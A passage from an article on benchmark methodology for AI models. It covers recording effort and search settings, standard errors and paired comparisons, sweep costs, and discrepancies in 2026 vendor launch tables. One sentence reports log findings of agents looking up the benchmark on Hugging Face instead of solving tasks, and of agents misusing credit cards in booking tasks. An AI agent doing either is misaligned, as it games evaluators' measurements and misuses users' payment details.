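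3. Send every setting explicitly, even where the chosen value matches the default, because the vendor may change the default. In a product comparison, leave the defaults alone and record what the API applied.
4. Run a pilot to find truncation and ignored parameters. If a limit truncates 5% of responses, a pilot of 20 questions has a 36% chance of missing the problem entirely, and one of 60 questions only a 5% chance. Include hard questions, and test the lowest and highest effort levels to see whether the reasoning token counts differ.
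5. Fix the settings in a dated file before the main run. If one of them has to change later, rerun every model. An evaluator who keeps adjusting settings after seeing scores can end up favouring a model without meaning to.
6. Send the models' requests in mixed order, so that an outage or a silent update doesn't fall on only one of them. Log every request and response in full, as the AGIBenchmark proxy does for requests.
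7. Vary the settings that could plausibly change the ranking, usually effort and, for models with web access, search.
8. Publish the settings beside the scores, along with the number of questions that the models actually attempted. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble. The missing problems make up 4.6% of the test, which is more than many of the leads people argue about.

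A pilot run can also catch grading faults. On GPQA-Diamond, where guessing gives 25%, Epoch AI recorded 15% for Yi-34B-Chat because the model often failed to give its answer in the required format. A score below chance nearly always indicates this kind of fault.

Evaluators should log which model produced each response. Anthropic's Fable models pass some requests to another Claude model when a safety filter intervenes, and *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers couldn't readily tell which model they were getting. In Anthropic's own multi-agent runs of Fable 5.1 on ProgramBench, a test of rebuilding programs, the fallback model completed at least one turn in 72% of attempts, but under 1% of all turns. This may hardly affect the score, but evaluators can't know that unless they count the fallback turns.

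### An example record

The record below covers one configuration of GPT-6 Astra on a 200-question research test. The results and the date in the model identifier are invented, but the prices are OpenAI's.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Model comparison at equal cost |
| Model identifier | `gpt-6-astra-2026-09-03` |
| Endpoint and host | Responses API, called directly at OpenAI |
| Reasoning effort | sent: medium; reported back: medium |
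| Mode and verbosity | standard; medium |
| Output limit | 128,000 tokens |
| Search tool | OpenAI web search, live pages, five blocked domains |
| Search parameters | `search_context_size`: medium; `return_token_budget`: unlimited; `max_tool_calls`: 30 |
| Runs | 200 questions × 3 repeats = 600 |
| Input tokens per run | median 24,000; 95th percentile 115,000 |
| Output tokens per run, including reasoning | median 6,200; 95th percentile 31,000 |
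| Searches per run | median 4; 95th percentile 13; none in 48 runs |
| Truncated responses | 4 (0.7%), marked wrong |
| Errors and retries | 11 failed requests, all successful on the first retry |
| Cost | $558, or $0.93 per run |
| Run dates | 10–12 November 2026 |
| Score | 62.0%, standard error 2.8 points |

The record should include the 95th percentile, the value that 95% of runs stay at or below, because a few long runs account for much of the cost. Multiplying the median token and search counts by their prices gives $0.59 per run, well below the actual average of $0.93. The 95th percentile also shows how close the longest runs come to the output limit.

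Two of the other fields help readers judge the score. In 48 runs (8%), the model answered from memory without searching, despite the "with search" label. The four truncated responses could have changed the score by at most 0.7 points, so the output limit is not a major concern.

A report should also state its retry rule, because evaluators treat failures differently. When Epoch AI compared hosting companies, it retried each failed question up to three times and marked it wrong if it still failed. For the scores on its public hub, it normally reruns questions until no errors remain.

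### Telling a setting's effect from noise

If a model answers n questions once each and gets a share p of them right, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score near 77% on GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or 3.0 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error √2 times as large, or 4.2 points. Two equally good configurations will therefore differ by more than 8 points about one time in twenty.

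When Epoch AI tested gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. But it saw variation in the same range when it repeated a single implementation without changing anything, so the 80% is not evidence that one prompt is better. The test also doesn't prove that prompts don't matter, because an experiment of this size would usually miss a real effect of 3 points.

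An evaluator can get more out of the same questions with a paired comparison. Questions that both configurations get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the difference, so only the disagreements matter. If A alone is right on x questions and B alone on y, the difference in scores is (x − y) / n, and its standard error is

√(x + y − (x − y)² / n) / n

Suppose A gets 158 of the 198 questions right and B gets 146, a lead of 6.1 points. Treating the scores as independent gives a 95% interval of about −2 to 14 points, so A might well be no better. But if the models disagree on only 24 questions, with A right on 18 and B right on 6, the standard error falls to 2.4 points and the interval narrows to between 1.3 and 10.8. If they disagreed on 60 questions, with A right on 36 and B on 24, the lead would be the same but the standard error would be 3.9 points, and the result would again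 be inconclusive. Readers can't work out the number of disagreements from two published percentages, which is a good reason to publish results for each question.

The same method works for comparing one model at two effort levels or with two search settings. If the evaluator runs each question more than once, they average each configuration's results on each question and subtract one average from the other. The standard error is the standard deviation of these n differences divided by √n, where n is the number of questions.

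Repeated attempts at a question should not be counted as extra questions. Three attempts at a question the model can't solve give almost no more information than one. Anthropic found that on two thirds of the 70 scientific tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, a given model succeeds either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time, so most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Even with 700 or more trials per model, Anthropic reports standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points.

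Anthropic reports an uncertainty of only 1.6 to 2 points for the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0. The simple formula gives matching figures if you count every trial as a separate question: 1.6 points for Fable 5.1's 990 trials and 1.9 for the 660 trials of Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards. If these tasks vary as much in difficulty as the scientific tasks, the uncertainty about how the models would do on other tasks of this kind is probably nearer 4 points.

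Testing every pair of configurations in a large sweep is likely to produce false positives. With 24 configurations there are 276 pairs, and if all the configurations were equally good, about 14 pairs would still differ significantly at the usual 5% level. The evaluator should choose the few comparisons that matter before seeing any scores.

### What a full sweep costs

Testing 4 models at 3 effort levels, with search on and off, on 200 questions with 3 repeats takes

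4 × 3 × 2 × 200 × 3 = 14,400 runs

At the example record's $0.93 per run, the sweep's 14,400 runs would cost about $13,400. Real averages vary widely. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) describes 21,730 agent runs that cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each, which would put the sweep at about $26,500. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra at max effort costs $6.24 per task on the Intelligence Index, which would put it at about $90,000. Artificial Analysis also measured 6.6 minutes per task for Astra at medium effort. At that rate, the sweep would take 66 days with runs done one after another, or about 32 hours with 50 running at once.

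A small team can drop most of this, and should drop repeats first. If half the variation in results comes from the questions and half from chance within each question, going from three repeats to one raises the standard error in the example from 2.8 to 3.4 points and saves two thirds of the money. With a fixed number of runs, adding questions is better than adding repeats.

Next, the team can run the search-off condition at a single effort level, where it mainly serves to show what the models already know. Two effort levels may be enough if they bracket the level of interest. That leaves

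4 × 2 × 200 = 1,600 runs with search, and 4 × 200 = 800 without

The total of 2,400 is a sixth of the full sweep and costs about $2,200 at the example's rate. With this smaller total, the team can't see the shape of the score curve or tell whether effort matters more with search than without. If two models finish close together, the team can repeat just those two models' runs, provided it set the rule for repeats in advance.

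Dropping the second effort level as well would be risky. Kapoor and Stroebl found that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in the majority of their runs, so an evaluator who tests only the top level may be testing a model at its least accurate setting. The pilot and the logs should also stay because they cost little, and without them an evaluator can waste the rest of the budget by failing to notice that a parameter was ignored.

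### What independent evaluators do

Four well-known evaluators differ in what they control. Artificial Analysis describes its index in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and Epoch AI describes its public hub. Kapoor and Stroebl's leaderboard covers nine models and nine benchmarks. ARC Prize describes its practice in its testing policy.

| Evaluator | Holds fixed | Varies | Publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
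| Artificial Analysis | nine tests, their weights, and the repeats for each | effort level | scores, output tokens and time per level; cost |
| Epoch AI's hub | prompting method, empty system prompt | model | task code, logs, token counts, error bars |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | the software that runs the agents | model, scaffold, benchmark | results and behaviour found in the logs |
| ARC Prize | a configuration for each model, with effort levels and token limits | effort level, harness | scores labelled by harness, cost, replays |

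Artificial Analysis shows most clearly how reasoning effort affects scores. It lists GPT-6 Astra at 43 for low effort, 52 for medium, 55 for high and xhigh, and 57 for max. At medium, the default, Astra scores 5 points lower than at max. Going from high to max doubles the output tokens and adds 2 points. Artificial Analysis also counts hidden reasoning tokens as each vendor's API reports them, according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. Outsiders can't rerun much of the index, because private tests make up 60% of its weight. Keeping those tests private protects them from leaks, but it means readers have to trust the evaluator.

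Epoch AI makes its results easier to check by letting anyone open a run and read each exchange, for most of the benchmarks it runs itself. A CAPTCHA is there to keep out bots that gather training data. Epoch usually runs GPQA-Diamond 16 times per model. Its error bars show one standard error either way, so a 95% interval would be roughly twice as wide. Epoch uses each API's default temperature, which means the vendor chooses that setting. It also calls OpenAI's models through Chat Completions, although OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface.

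Epoch AI's separate capabilities index, which combines 59 benchmarks, instead uses a model's highest score on each benchmark across effort levels and hosts. This suits an index meant to capture the upper end of what a model can do. But the result may combine max effort on one test with medium on another, in which case it doesn't reflect any single configuration that someone could run.

Reading the logs can reveal problems that scores alone can't. Kapoor and Stroebl used a language model to do this and found agents searching Hugging Face for the benchmark instead of solving the task, and others misusing credit cards in flight-booking tasks.

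ARC Prize's cost figures also help, because they rule out extra spending as the reason GPT-6 Astra scored higher with the adapter. The run with the standard harness at max effort cost $26,000 and scored 62.7%, while the run with the adapter at high effort cost $19,000 and scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page mentions a $10,000 ceiling on what a system may cost to run. Both Astra runs exceeded that, so ARC Prize presumably makes exceptions or applies the ceiling only to some entries.

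### Launch tables in September 2026

Far more people see vendors' launch tables than these methods pages. In one week of September 2026, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Fable 5.1, each with a table comparing it with rivals. Marie (2026) argues in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that a company runs its own model for such a table but copies many of the other scores from leaderboards or rivals' announcements. The companies' own pages support this. Anthropic says it took competitors' figures from published results, and OpenAI's row for Humanity's Last Exam repeats Anthropic's three scores.

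The three companies also followed different rules on effort. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 at max effort and averaged five trials unless it noted otherwise. OpenAI reported "the maximum at any effort". Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* page lists the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 at max effort, but the older Muse Spark 1.2 at xhigh. The apparent improvement from Muse Spark 1.2 to 1.3 therefore includes a change in effort level. None of these comparisons tests default settings, and customers couldn't buy the max level of Muse Spark 1.3 at launch. TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* reports that Meta was still holding that level back for safety testing.

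Some models appear in more than one of the tables, so their scores reveal where the conditions differed.

| Benchmark and model | Anthropic's table | OpenAI's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench, Opus 5 | 26.9 | 26.9 | 50.3 |
| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6 | 18.1 | 46.7 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (partial credit), Opus 5 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 68.3 |
| HealthBench Professional, Fable 5.1 | 62.1 | 58.1 | – |
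| HealthBench Professional, Fable 5 | 63.3 | 60.9 | – |
| DeepSWE v1.1, Opus 5 | – | 73.7 | 74.0 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (Elo rating), Opus 5 | 1824 | – | 1824 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (Elo rating), GPT-5.6 Sol | 1711 | – | 1710 |

AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, is the clearest example of the danger of merging scores from different companies' tables. Meta lists Muse Spark 1.3 at 49.6, OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at 41.4, and Anthropic lists Fable 5.1 at 31.4. Merging the tables would put Muse first by a wide margin. But Muse is slightly behind Opus 5 in Meta's own table, and Opus 5 is behind both Astra and Fable 5.1 in OpenAI's table. The companies must have used different test versions, harnesses or scoring rules, as Marie suggests.

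The pages explain some of the other gaps. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, Anthropic corrected some tasks and grading scripts, while OpenAI used a subset that works offline. For HealthBench Professional, OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and adjusted the scores for length. Astra's score of 63.4 is 2.5 points above Fable 5's in OpenAI's table, but only 0.1 above the Fable 5 score Anthropic published. Both tables still put Fable 5 ahead of Fable 5.1. The GDPval-AA ratings agree almost perfectly because Artificial Analysis produces them all.

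A footnote can change how a score should be read. Anthropic's published FrontierCode scores for Fable 5.1, like those for Opus 5, come from runs without an instruction that reduced unrequested changes. OpenAI gave Astra a message telling it to avoid "unrelated cleanup and unnecessary complexity", then listed its 53.3 on the main set beside Fable 5.1's 50.9. OpenAI says the message resembles one in Codex, its coding product, and that it didn't optimise the wording for the test. The score is therefore reasonable for comparing products, but the message could account for the whole 2.4-point lead when comparing models.

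Limits can also lower the older model's score in a vendor's own table. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol has scores of both 5.5% and 11.5% on the security benchmark. OpenAI's table uses the lower score, which a footnote attributes to a limit of 300 turns. Astra scored 39.0%, so its lead is large with either score, but the table overstates it by 6 points.

The companies deserve credit for disclosing most of this. Anthropic reports that no Fable 5.1 run on OfficeQA, a document test, hit the output limit before giving a final answer, which few evaluators state. Meta's rules seem generous to rivals. For the first Muse Spark, *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* says Meta used the more favourable of a rival's published score and Meta's own reproduction. According to Tenten, Meta took a similar approach for version 1.3, but warned that its settings for other companies' models were "best-effort".

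Tables also change after launch. Marie recorded OpenAI's Terminal-Bench 4.0 figures for Fable 5 and Opus 5 as 42.0 and 52.3, the same as Anthropic's. OpenAI's page now lists 44.5 and 52.6. Anyone who cites a launch table should save a dated copy.

### Judging a table when the settings are missing

A reader can sometimes recover a missing setting by looking for the same number elsewhere. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) examines Anthropic's launch table for Opus 5.5, which compares it only with Opus 5. Maier reports that Anthropic's launch page gives max effort as the test setting but doesn't give the effort level for the Opus 5 column. Opus 5.5 scored 58.7% on Terminal-Bench-Science, double Opus 5's 29.0%, and Maier suspects that Anthropic may have tested the older model under conditions that didn't suit it.

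For this row, the answer is in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, published three weeks earlier. It gives the same 29.0% for Opus 5, from 840 trials at maximum effort, and the public leaderboard lists 30.0%. Even a severe mismatch in effort settings would also probably not explain a 30-point gap, because going from low to max effort changed Opus 5's score on FrontierBench by about 18 points.

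The FrontierCode row looks less reliable. Maier lists 48.0 for Opus 5 and 54.4 for Opus 5.5, but Opus 5 has scored 53.4 on the main set at medium effort. Assuming the row uses that set, 48.0 may be a fair score for Opus 5 at max effort, where it tends to make unrequested changes. Someone who runs each model at its best effort level should expect an improvement of about 1 point rather than the 6.4 in the table.

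When no score with matching settings exists, the reader can compare the lead with how much the unreported setting could plausibly change the score. One step of effort above low usually changed the coding scores by up to 3.5 points, while a cap on search turns changed OpenRouter's research scores by 27 to 42 points. A 5-point lead on a web research test is therefore weak evidence if the search settings aren't reported, however many questions the test has.

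A comparison should also check whether chance could explain the gap. In two companies' tables, Muse Spark 1.3 scores 75.4 on DeepSWE and Astra scores 74.1. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, so a single run near 75% has a standard error of about 4 points. Even if every setting matched, a 1.3-point lead would be very weak evidence that Muse Spark is the better model.

An independent rerun is the best check on a published score, though it isn't always conclusive. Epoch AI finds that developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond generally match independent results, but it reports standard errors of around 2–3% in its data on these scores, so it could miss a small exaggeration. One exception is Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a published score of 65%, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings but can't identify them, because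 published scores often come without the prompt and temperature.
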